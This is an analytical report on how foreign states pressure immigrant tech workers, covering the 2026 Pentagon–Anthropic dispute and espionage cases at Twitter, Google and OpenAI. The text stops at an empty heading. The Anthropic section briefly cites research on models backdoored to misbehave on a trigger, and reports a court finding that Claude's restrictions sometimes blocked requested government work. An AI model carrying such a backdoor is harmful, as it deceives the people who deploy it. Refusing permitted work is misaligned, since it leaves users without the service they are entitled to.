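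| 28 | People who obstruct intelligence work can face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if they commit a crime |

Read broadly, Articles 7 and 10 of China's National Intelligence Law oblige every Chinese citizen to help Chinese intelligence, wherever they live. The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling reached this conclusion in 2019. Article 7 has no geographical limit, and Article 10 covers intelligence work abroad. On this reading, a Chinese citizen with a US green card would be bound, but a naturalised American would not, because China does not recognise dual nationality and its law treats people who settle abroad and take another citizenship as no longer Chinese.

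Lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun argued for a narrower reading of the law in an opinion for the telecommunications company Huawei. They stressed the words "in accordance with the law" and the protections in Article 8, and said the law did not reach Huawei's foreign subsidiaries. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that such limits have little practical value because no Chinese court would enforce them against the security services.

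Jeremy Daum, who translates and analyses Chinese legislation, has argued that both sides give the text too much weight. Chinese officials pressed people for help long before 2017 and would not need Article 7 to do so now. Article 7 also doesn't help them much with someone in California who refuses, since they cannot arrest her there. Article 28 punishes obstruction, but it is uncertain whether quietly declining a request would count.

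Daum's view fits the evidence best. None of the people who described pressure to the consortium or to Amnesty needed to be shown a statute, because they knew what police could do to their parents. The law may still make refusing feel riskier, and it gives officials a legitimate-sounding reason to cite. But China has far less power over a Chinese engineer whose whole family lives in Vancouver than over one whose parents live in Shanghai, even though both are under the same legal duty.

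### How the two governments' holds interact

A foreign worker has more to fear from her home government if her host government may send her back. Suppose a Chinese intelligence officer asks a Chinese engineer abroad for a document. If she refuses, her relatives may suffer whether or not she keeps her visa. If she also has to return to China, officials there can punish her too. The harm she can expect from refusing is *r* + *p* × *h*, where *r* is the harm to her relatives, *p* is the chance that she has to go back, and *h* is the harm she would suffer there.

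Suppose *r* is 10 and *h* is 100, on an arbitrary scale. If she is on an H-1B and sees a 20 percent chance of having to leave, the total is 30. A green card might reduce that chance to 1 percent and the total to 11. It lowers only the part of the total that depends on her having to leave, so it would help a great deal if she had criticised the government online and had no close family in China, but little if her main fear was for her parents.

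| What the home government can do | Temporary status | Green card | US citizenship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a passport | Endangers her right to stay | Mainly restricts travel | No effect |
| Stop her from leaving after a visit | Possible | Possible | Possible, though US diplomats may help |
| Punish her after the US sends her back | Possible | Unlikely | Almost impossible |
| Threaten her relatives | Possible | Possible | Possible |
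| Claim a legal duty to assist | Yes | Yes | Not under Chinese law |

Insecure immigration status also gives an employee a reason not to report an approach by her home government. She may worry that if she tells the FBI a Chinese officer has contacted her, the US government will mark her as a risk and refuse her next renewal. If she stays silent, the officer can also threaten to reveal that she failed to report him.

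Most of the people the journalists' consortium interviewed had not reported the threats to the authorities where they lived, because they feared retaliation from China or doubted that the police could help. Many of those who did report them got no follow-up. In many of the cases Freedom House has recorded, host governments themselves detained people or deported them to the states that wanted them.

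The link between immigration status and failure to report an approach is mostly inferred. The consortium's interviewees included people with secure status, and the reasons they gave for staying silent were fear of China and lack of faith in the police, not fear for their visas. No study has compared otherwise similar employees with and without green cards to see who reports an approach. Such a study would be hard to run because people who conceal contacts from the FBI are unlikely to disclose them to a researcher.

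A threat from home can occasionally strengthen a person's right to stay, because someone who fears persecution may qualify for asylum. But asylum law only covers persecution for certain reasons, such as religion or political opinion. An engineer pressured to copy a file would have to show that her case fits one of those reasons, and to do that she would have to tell the US government about the pressure.

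### The Pentagon's claim about Anthropic's staff

In March 2026 Emil Michael, the US under secretary of war for research and engineering, argued in court that the AI company Anthropic was a greater security risk because of its foreign employees. The dispute was over the military's use of Claude.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, asked Anthropic in the autumn of 2025 to permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to agree within three days.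 Otherwise, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency on February 27 to stop using its products. The same day, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop doing business with the company. Michael wrote a four-page memo explaining the reasons for the designation on March 2, and it was formally issued the next day. Michael had also been negotiating the contract, and on March 4 he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

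Michael made the claim about foreign staff later in March, in a declaration he gave after Anthropic had sued. According to JBizNews' *Anthropic Faces Pentagon Scrutiny Over Foreign Workforce Risks*, he wrote that Anthropic employed many foreign nationals, including many from China, to build and support its models. He said this raised "the degree of adversarial risk" if those employees complied with the National Intelligence Law. Other leading laboratories might have similar risks, he wrote, but their security practices and record of trustworthy behaviour reduced them. He wrote that Anthropic was different because its leaders had shown that they intended to prevent lawful military uses of its models.

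The argument depends on several premises, and they are not equally strong:

1. Anthropic employs many Chinese nationals in jobs that matter.
2. The Chinese state could make some of them help it.
3. Those employees could damage or steal something the US military depends on.
4. Anthropic's leaders are less able or less willing than other laboratories' leaders to prevent this.

The first claim is plausible, but "many" is vague, and Anthropic's H-1B approvals do not show how many of its staff are Chinese. For the second, Michael relied on the National Intelligence Law, which is China's weakest means of pressuring someone in California. Relatives in China would have been a better argument, but he would still have needed to know how many of the employees had close family there.

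The third premise is true of theft. An employee with access to model weights could copy them for China, though that would not interfere with the military's existing copy of Claude. Sabotage is harder. Anthropic gave the court evidence that nobody at the company can reach or change a model once it is running on the department's systems, and the government did not dispute it. A saboteur would have to corrupt a new model during training, and the department and its cloud providers test each model before they use it. Those tests can fail. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2024 that developers can train a model to misbehave only when it meets a particular trigger, and that standard safety training may not remove the behaviour.

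Michael accepted that other laboratories might have similar staff, so his case against Anthropic in particular depends on the fourth premise. Public evidence supports him about the other laboratories, since Meta's Superintelligence Lab and OpenAI's GPT-5 team also included people from China or with Chinese degrees. The department was willing to work with OpenAI, which announced an agreement with it on the day Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic.

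How trustworthy a company's leaders are has little effect on whether Chinese police can frighten an engineer's parents. But leaders can reduce the security risk by limiting access to the weights, monitoring downloads and making it safe for staff to report an approach. A department that relies on a company to take these steps, and to admit when they fail, has a fair reason to care whether the company's leaders are honest. Michael could therefore have supported his case with evidence that Anthropic had neglected security or hidden a breach. Instead, he pointed to its refusal to let the military use Claude for two purposes, including autonomous weapons. A company's willingness to accept contract terms doesn't show how careful it is about security.

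People who follow the industry replied that Anthropic had a reputation for being strict about insider threats. The department's own conduct partly supports them. Its counterintelligence agency had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the disputed restrictions were already in force. But this kind of vetting examines a company's leaders and any foreign control over it, not the trustworthiness of every engineer. Anthropic has also acknowledged that the tighter security standard it introduced in May 2025 was not meant to stop employees compromised by a state. Its reputation is therefore good evidence that it was no worse than its rivals, but does little to rebut the claim that all of them are exposed.

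The June order that shut out Anthropic's foreign staff did not rest on Michael's argument, judging by the letter that Freifeld and Shepardson described.

### What the courts decided

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to challenge him in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

| | District court in California, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
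|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, passed after Congress grew concerned about attacks on military systems | Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on government technology purchases |
| Risk the law covers | That "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | That "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product, or extract data |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
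| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |
| Use of the workforce claim | None | None among the stated reasons |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, held that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond before acting. She also held that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage. By the time she ruled, the government had dropped its original argument that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. It had also conceded that the company's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. She wrote that the only remaining factor unique to Anthropic was "trust".

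The judge's 59-page order does not mention Anthropic's foreign employees, so it neither accepts nor rejects the workforce claim. She noted that Michael's two March declarations came after the decision they were meant to explain, and she treated the government's changing explanations as a sign that its stated reasons were not the real ones. The government needed a factor unique to Anthropic, and the workforce claim could not have provided one because Michael had written that other laboratories might have similar risks.

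This is odd, because the claim fits the law better than the argument the government pursued. Congress wrote Section 3252 with hostile outsiders in mind, and the department's 2012 instructions describe the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". An engineer whom China had forced to corrupt a model would clearly fit that description. If officials had evidence of such a case at Anthropic, or even of poor controls against one, they would have had every reason to lead with it. They may have had classified evidence and chosen not to use it, but the judge noted that they had filed the entire record publicly.

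The appeals court reached the opposite result by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas gave three main reasons for finding a security risk: Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a dispute over a military operation abroad had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. None of these reasons concerns the nationality of Anthropic's staff. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which goes through the opinion in detail, also lists no reason related to the workforce.

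The majority held that the government need not show that Anthropic had a bad motive, because the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower law she applied. But it disagreed with her about free speech, finding that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a term he considered essential. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deliberate subversion and deception, but not a supplier that is open about the limits it sets.

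The ruling could still make a future case about foreign staff easier for the government. "Any person" includes an employee acting for a foreign state, and such an employee might extract data. The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" with Anthropic without first examining each possible use of Claude. A later secretary could argue that he may likewise exclude a company because of its Chinese engineers without first establishing whether anyone can put pressure on them. He would still have to find in writing that the step was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Moving a few people off a sensitive project would be an obvious alternative. No court has decided whether a company's workforce alone could justify a designation.

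Both rulings may change. The government was expected to appeal Judge Lin's decision, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it had lost. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company objected to giving the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors with no evidence of hostility, and to his skipping the notice Congress required. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of former security officials supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

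*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

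## Cases in technology firms and what moved the people involved

US prosecutors have charged former employees of Twitter, Google and OpenAI in cases with links to foreign states. Juries convicted one man from Twitter and one from Google. Another Twitter employee left the country before the FBI could arrest him, and the OpenAI engineer has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. No court has decided whether foreign staff make an AI company a security risk.

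### Twitter and Saudi Arabia

In 2014 Saudi officials wanted to identify people who criticised the royal family on Twitter under false names. Some Twitter employees could look up users' email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which can reveal a user's approximate location.

Ahmad Abouammo, who managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East, was one of those employees. Courthouse News described him as a dual US and Lebanese citizen. He had no US visa to lose, and Saudi Arabia could not refuse him a passport because it was not his home government.

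The Saudi requests began small in April 2014, when a public relations firm working for the Saudi embassy asked Abouammo to verify a news personality's account, according to BuzzFeed News' *How Saudi Arabia infiltrated Twitter*, which draws on the FBI's complaint. He then arranged a tour of Twitter's headquarters for a group that reportedly included Bader al-Asaker, an aide to Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince. In December he met al-Asaker in London, where they discussed an anonymous critic with more than a million followers. Abouammo came home with a luxury watch, and about a week later he began looking up the critic's email address and phone number. Gizmodo reported that, according to the complaint, al-Asaker paid him roughly $300,000 in all.

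A jury convicted Abouammo in August 2022 on six counts, including acting as an unregistered foreign agent, as Straight Arrow News' *Former Twitter worker found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia* reports. The jury acquitted him on five others. His lawyers had argued that he was only doing his job and that the watch and money were gifts. The judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison.

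An appeals court upheld the convictions in December 2024 but ordered a new sentencing. The US Supreme Court agreed on December 5, 2025, to hear his case (*Joint Appendix*, 2026). The justices took it to consider whether prosecutors could try him in San Francisco for giving FBI agents a false invoice at his home in Seattle. That dispute affects only the charge of falsifying a record, not his conviction as a foreign agent.

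Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen, was an engineer who helped keep Twitter's website running. According to Middle East Eye's *How Saudi Arabia infiltrated Twitter with bribes and bling*, he told his wife in May 2015 about a call from Ahmed Almutairi, who described himself as an adviser to a senior member of the royal family. Prosecutors allege that Alzabarah then flew to Washington to meet al-Asaker and began looking up users within a week of his return. He allegedly viewed the data of more than 6,000 people, including at least 33 whose details the Saudi police had already asked Twitter to disclose.

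The New York Times reported in 2018 that Western intelligence officials had warned Twitter about Ali Alzabarah. According to Security Magazine's account of the complaint, managers confronted him in December 2015, and he asked Almutairi and others to help him flee and left the United States the next day. The US Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* lists him and Almutairi as defendants in the same indictment. Neither has stood trial, so no jury has tested the evidence against them.

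Alzabarah's motives are harder to establish than Abouammo's. He first came to the United States on a scholarship, but he had finished his degrees and worked at Twitter for almost two years before the alleged approach. Prosecutors have not alleged that anyone threatened to make him repay the scholarship. According to the complaint, he wrote private notes about wanting a permanent position that would secure his future and his family's, which suggests that he hoped for a reward. But a Saudi citizen who expects to go home one day may also find it hard to refuse an invitation from the royal court, even if officials never state the consequences of refusing.

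His flight to Saudi Arabia is weak evidence that he did not fear its government. If he had helped the Saudi state only because it threatened his parents, he might have asked the FBI to protect him. But he might also have thought that Saudi Arabia was the only place where he could escape a US prison and keep his parents safe.

The leaks could harm Twitter's users much more than the company. One Saudi man who had mocked the government anonymously was sentenced to 20 years in prison. He blamed Twitter for his exposure in a lawsuit, which Fortune described in *Saudi who anonymously mocked the kingdom sues Twitter after being exposed* (2023).

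### The recordings at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Its contents were encrypted. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes the charge against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked for the company as an engineer since July 2025. Security cameras had filmed him near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. On October 5, a hidden camera filmed him allegedly checking the device.

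The FBI arrested Alfozan on October 9, three days before he planned to fly to Saudi Arabia on a one-way ticket, on parental leave with his wife and infant son. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or copied model weights, source code or customer data.

Most of the evidence of a Saudi connection comes from a memo that prosecutors filed to keep Alfozan in jail. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports that prosecutors alleged he had exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family in 2025 and 2026. The royal told him about a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia and repeatedly asked him to join it. "Saudi needs you more then the US!" the royal wrote in May 2026, and Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors took as agreement. When the royal asked when he would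 leave OpenAI, Alfozan said he would wait until his stock vested.

These messages describe a job offer. The royal may have wanted only an experienced engineer, and staying at a company for stock is common in San Francisco. Investigators also found a list headed "Riyadh tasks", which included getting an apartment, a job for his wife and a Saudi passport for his son. Saudi officials could have withheld the passport as leverage, but prosecutors have not alleged that they did.

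Prosecutors alleged that after the arrest, a Saudi military official bought business-class seats to Saudi Arabia for Alfozan's wife and son, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, adds that lawyers on both sides said his wife had left earlier than those tickets would have allowed. The purchase is evidence that the Saudi government wanted to help the family or wanted them home, but it came too late to explain why anyone hid a recorder in September. His wife and son are now where Saudi officials could put pressure on them, which might affect what he is willing to tell US investigators.

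The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles also offered to cover Alfozan's entire bail. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse compared the offer to a "blank check" and kept him in custody, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The offer had no limit, which was unusual, but Saudi Arabia has paid bail for citizens with no connection to spying. In 2016 its consulate put up $100,000 for a student charged over a fatal hit-and-run in Portland, Oregon, and he later fled the country. The offer is therefore better evidence that Alfozan might flee than that he was a spy.

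Prosecutors have left Alfozan's motive open. They wrote in October that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). Neither explanation involves pressure on him, and no public account of the case includes a claim that Saudi officials threatened him or his relatives.

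The former OpenAI engineer faces one count of intercepting private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, and his trial should begin on January 20, 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, and a jury could convict him without finding that he was working for anyone else. EconoTimes' *FBI Weighs Additional Economic Espionage Charge in OpenAI Recorder Case* (2026) reported in late October that investigators were considering whether he had planned to share information with Saudi officials, but it did not report that he had shared any.

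A month later, Alfozan's lawyer told the court that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of secret work for Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which cites a CNBC report. On November 24, Judge Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond, saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now." Alfozan was to pay half the bond, and three long-standing friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

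The next day, prosecutors asked for his return to custody. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that prosecutors said investigators had found dozens of recordings, many of which might contain trade secrets, and that at least one captured a meeting with representatives of a foreign government. They also said he had sorted AI-generated transcripts by date and content, and had been in contact with the Saudi communications ministry. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that a hearing on the request was due on December 3.

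If the new claims are true, he recorded the meetings systematically, which makes idle curiosity a less likely motive. The claims do not show that he gave the recordings to anyone. He could have sorted them the same way if he was planning to start a company or impress a new employer.

The case also widens the estimate of which employees a state could use. Someone who hides a recorder behind a television can capture plans for unreleased models without having access to the weights or authority over releases. A foreign state could therefore use even the recruiter on a visa, if his badge lets him into the rooms where those plans are discussed.

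### Google's AI chip secrets

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer. He had access to confidential information about the company's supercomputing data centres, including the chips Google uses to train its AI models. In May 2022 he began uploading files to a personal account, and he eventually took more than a thousand. Before uploading the files, he copied their contents into a notes application on his work laptop and saved them as PDFs, which helped him avoid detection.

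Within weeks of Ding's first uploads, a young Chinese company offered to make him its chief technology officer, according to Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024). The job paid about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and stock. He later founded his own AI company in China while still working for Google. While he was in China, another employee scanned his badge at a Google office in the United States, which made it look as if he was there.

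Google questioned him in December 2023 after detecting further uploads. He said he wanted a record of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own firm. Google then examined his earlier activity, found the rest of the uploads and contacted the FBI.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Each theft count carries up to 10 years in prison, and each espionage count up to 15.

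Ding wanted to become rich by building a company, and he presented this as a service to his country. He told potential colleagues that they could copy and improve Google's computing platform. He also applied to a Chinese government programme that rewards people who bring expertise to the country, and wrote that he would help China reach an international standard in computing power. Applicants for government money tend to stress the public good, so the application doesn't prove that patriotism motivated him more than profit did.

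Ding's espionage convictions did not require proof that the Chinese government had asked him for anything. Under the Economic Espionage Act, a thief is guilty if he intends or knows that his theft will benefit a foreign government or an organisation it controls. Prosecutors presented evidence that Ding hoped for Chinese state support, but not that a Chinese official had threatened him or sent him to Google.

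### What moved the four employees

| Person | Citizenship | Access | Gain offered or sought | Alleged threat | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmad Abouammo | US and Lebanese | Twitter users' contact details | A watch and about $300,000 | None | Convicted |
| Ali Alzabarah | Saudi | Data on more than 6,000 Twitter users | A secure job, according to his notes | None | Charged, never tried |
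| Linwei Ding | Chinese | Google's chip and data centre designs | An executive job, then his own company | None | Convicted |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan | Saudi | OpenAI's offices | A job in Saudi Arabia, with no proven link to the recordings | None | Charged with illegal recording, not espionage |

All four cases involve money or a career, although in Alfozan's this may be unrelated to the alleged crime. Nobody has alleged that a government threatened any of the four people over a visa, a passport or a relative. Abouammo's case most weakens the argument for protecting a firm by excluding foreigners, because he was an American whom Saudi Arabia paid when it could not easily have coerced him.

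The other three came from countries known to have pressured their citizens abroad, so coercion was possible, but their governments may not have needed it. Offering an engineer a good job takes less effort than threatening him, and he is less likely to report it to the FBI, particularly if he already wants to go home.

An offer can also make a later threat possible. Once an employee has taken money for a small favour, the person who paid can threaten to tell the employer. An engineer on an H-1B would then risk losing her job and her right to stay, and perhaps going to prison. Intelligence services have long used this method, though nobody has alleged it in these four cases.

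### Wider counts of spies

Four cases are too few to show how often states use threats. Three larger collections cover many more, but each counts something different.

The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) has studied the motives of American spies for decades. Its analyst Katherine Herbig examined 173 people in a 2008 report and 209 in a 2017 update, which covered cases from 1947 onward. She used public sources such as court records and press reports, and sorted motives into categories such as money, divided loyalties, resentment of an employer, a wish to please someone, and coercion.

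Money was the most common motive for spying during the Cold War. Divided loyalties became much more important after 1990, and Herbig found in 2008 that about 80 percent of the spies from this later period had received no payment. Around 35 percent were naturalised citizens, and 58 percent had foreign relatives or other ties abroad. This group included only a few dozen people, so a few cases could change these percentages noticeably.

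Coercion was among the rarest motives. One reason is that about two-thirds of the spies after 1990 had volunteered, according to Herbig's figures, and volunteers are not usually responding to a threat. Recruiters could have pressured at most about a third of the group into starting, and they often used money, friendship or an appeal to loyalty instead.

A state that threatens someone may also offer them money. Roy Rhodes, an American sergeant at the US embassy in Moscow in the early 1950s, spent a drunken night with a Russian woman who later told him she was pregnant. Soviet officers used this to pressure him into giving them information, and they also paid him. A researcher who had to choose a single motive for the case could reasonably choose either coercion or money.

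Herbig's studies are of little use for measuring threats over immigration status, because they cover American spies, most of whom held security clearances and few of whom had a visa that could be revoked. Spies with foreign relatives are a better comparison for AI staff, because a foreign government could have threatened those relatives. Even in this group, such threats seem to have been uncommon, and loyalty to another country was a more frequent explanation for spying.

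In a 2021 Cato Institute study, Alex Nowrasteh identified 1,485 people who had committed espionage or related crimes against the United States between 1990 and 2019. He counted both people born abroad and native-born Americans, but he studied the risk from immigration rather than why people spied.

| Place of birth | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the United States | 890 | 59.9% |
| United States | 583 | 39.3% |
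| Unknown | 12 | 0.8% |

Immigrants were heavily over-represented, since they made up only 8 to 14 percent of the US population in those years. But 890 people over 30 years is about 30 a year, in a country with tens of millions of immigrants. Nowrasteh also counted related crimes such as illegal exports of controlled goods, which probably explains why Mexico ranked second among the foreign countries of birth. Firms were the victims in only about one case in six.

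The 59.9 percent figure also combines naturalised citizens and green card holders with people on temporary visas, the only group that needs its status renewed. The over-representation is therefore weak evidence that insecure immigration status makes people spy. Loyalty to a country of birth, family connections and business opportunities there could all explain the over-representation without any threat to immigration status.

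The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, keeps a list of reported Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. The 2023 edition contained 224 cases. Among those where CSIS could identify who was responsible and what they wanted, 49 percent involved Chinese officials or military personnel, 41 percent involved private Chinese citizens, and 10 percent involved non-Chinese people, usually Americans whom Chinese officials had recruited. Just over half of the cases concerned commercial technology.

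Many entries on the CSIS list describe hacking from China, which requires no employee inside the target company. CSIS also left out more than 1,200 intellectual property lawsuits and many smuggling cases. The list is good evidence that China wants American companies' technology. But CSIS did not classify motives, so nobody can tell from the list how many of the private citizens wanted money, admired the government or feared for their parents.

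Coercion is therefore rare where researchers have looked for it, but none of the three collections measures how often states threaten someone's immigration status. The closest evidence is still the accounts of immigrants who were not spies but said FBI agents had pressed them to become informants.

### Who is missing from the records

Court records cannot show what share of threats succeed, because nobody knows how many threats states have made. Prosecutors charge people who did something illegal, and an engineer who refuses to copy a file, reports the request or quietly changes jobs has committed no crime, even if an official threatened her brother. Surveys such as David Tobin's of Uyghurs in Britain can reach people who have come under pressure, few of whom would appear in a list of spies.

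Some people who give in to pressure also commit no crime. If the engineer in San Francisco approves a safety test because she fears for her visa, she may have broken her employer's rules, but prosecutors are unlikely to call it espionage. The same applies to a researcher who stops criticising a government or declines to join a sensitive project. The cases are therefore better evidence about stolen information than about decisions changed under pressure.

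Investigators can also find evidence of payment more easily than evidence of pressure on a person's family. The payments to Abouammo left bank records, and he kept a watch that he could try to sell. A police visit to an engineer's parents in Shanghai would leave no evidence that an American investigator could easily obtain.

Known cases could understate coercion if investigators catch coerced employees less often than paid ones. In a hypothetical case, a state obtains secrets from 100 employees, paying 80 and threatening 20. If investigators catch 30 percent of the paid employees and 10 percent of the threatened ones, they catch 24 paid employees and two coerced ones. Only 8 percent of the known cases would then involve coercion, although the true share was 20 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real detection rates.

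Defendants have a reason to correct this bias, because a spy who acted after someone threatened his mother will usually look less blameworthy than one who took $300,000. US courts generally accept duress as a complete defence only when the threat was of imminent death or serious injury, so a threat to a brother's business licence would not be enough, but a judge could still impose a shorter sentence because of it. Few defendants have publicly claimed coercion, which suggests that it is uncommon among the people prosecutors catch. This evidence is weaker for defendants who still have relatives within the state's reach, because speaking up could bring about the harm they fear.

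Governments keep some cases secret because a trial would expose classified information or because they would rather watch a spy than arrest him. They may also deport a foreign suspect without charging him. Companies, too, may handle a theft quietly, for example to protect their reputation with customers. Nobody can tell from the public cases whether coercion is more common in the hidden ones.

Another problem with counts by nationality is that investigators do not look equally hard at everyone. If the FBI examines Chinese-born engineers twice as often as others, it will find more crimes among them even if all groups offend at the same rate. It will also make more mistakes, as several failed prosecutions of Chinese-born scientists suggest. Uneven scrutiny may explain part of the over-representation in Nowrasteh's figures, but probably not all, since foreign governments also look for recruits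 among people who speak their language and have reasons to visit.

Espionage cases are an especially poor guide to pressure from the host government, because the Justice Department brings them against people who secretly work for other countries. An American official who demanded a favour from an engineer in return for her green card would not fit that description. His conduct would be more likely to come to light in a lawsuit like Muhammad Tanvir's, and only if the engineer was willing to sue the government while it was still deciding whether she could stay.

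## What security screening looks for and what it can find

Employers screen staff to identify people who might betray secrets, or could be forced to by a state, before they can do so. A threat to an engineer's brother leaves no trace in her records, so screeners mostly look for circumstances that would make a threat possible, such as close relatives in a country known for spying. They can therefore identify people vulnerable to pressure much more easily than people already under it.

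### Security clearances

The US government vets people who need access to classified information. An applicant fills in a long form, the SF-86, about relatives, travel, debts and past conduct. Investigators check the answers, and an official decides the case under the 13 *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines*, known as SEAD-4. The Director of National Intelligence issued these guidelines as Security Executive Agent, and they took effect in June 2017. Three of them bear most directly on pressure from abroad.

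| Guideline | What counts against an applicant | What counts in the applicant's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign influence | Contact with relatives or friends abroad that raises the risk of pressure; large foreign property or business interests | Casual, infrequent contact; deep ties to the United States; prompt reporting of approaches and threats |
| Foreign preference | Hiding a foreign passport; taking a job with a foreign government | A second citizenship that comes only from birth or parents |
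| Finances | Unpaid debts; wealth with no known source | Debts that followed a job loss or illness, if the person handled them responsibly |

Officials must consider everything they know about a person, good and bad, and resolve any doubt in favour of national security. They look for warning signs because, in the directive's words, there is "no positive test for allegiance".

Under the 2005 guidelines, using a foreign citizenship, for instance by holding a foreign passport, could be a reason to refuse a clearance. ClearanceJobs (2017), a news site for people with clearances, described the revised guideline on foreign preference as the only major change in the new version. A second citizenship now counts against an American only if she hides it or if it conflicts with US interests. Officials still consider where an applicant's relatives live and whether that country has a record of targeting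 Americans for secrets.

Applicants with foreign ties are sometimes approved and sometimes refused. The Department of Defense (2017) approved a person with ties to Afghanistan for access to sensitive information. Coacher (2022), an administrative judge in the same department, denied a clearance to an applicant who had not eased concerns about foreign influence.

An AI firm could not simply adopt this system. Only US citizens can normally get a clearance, so officials have little experience applying the guidelines to an engineer on an H-1B. The foreign influence guideline also covers only pressure from foreign interests. An official who followed it would ask the engineer in San Francisco about her brother in India, but not whether another US official could threaten her visa.

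### Contacts instead of nationality

US arms-export rules offer another model, although the relevant part applies to foreign companies that receive American defence technology, not to laboratories in the United States. Those companies once needed separate US permission for employees who held another country's nationality. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011), an amendment to the rules, let them instead screen such employees for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries.

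The current version is in the eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*. The company checks whether an employee has ties to a restricted country, such as regular travel there, business with people from there, a home there or a salary from there. The employee signs a promise not to pass on the technology without permission. The company must keep its screening records for five years and show them to US officials on request. Instead of this process, it can rely on a security clearance from its own government.

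Nationality alone does not bar anyone. But an employee who has substantive contacts with people from the most restricted countries, which include China, is presumed to be a risk, and only the State Department can set that presumption aside.

Contact with "nationals" of a restricted country can count, but the department explained in 2011 that it did not intend to exclude people merely for having relatives in such a country or travelling there. Weekly phone calls to parents in Shanghai should therefore not be enough to disqualify a Chinese engineer. The department did want closer scrutiny of contacts with government officials, including relatives. This distinction makes sense for recruitment, because an official in the family could make the approach, but it is less useful against coercion, because police can threaten relatives who are not officials just as easily.

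One commenter on the 2011 rule wanted to keep judging employees by nationality or place of birth, and cited Chi Mak, Greg Chung and Noshir Gowadia, engineers whom US courts had convicted in cases involving technology for China. The department replied that the rule would not have affected the three men, who were naturalised Americans, and that all of them would have failed a test based on contacts. But investigators had already uncovered those contacts by the time the department replied. Before that, officials had vetted all three men and granted them US security clearances.

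### Graduated vetting at an AI firm

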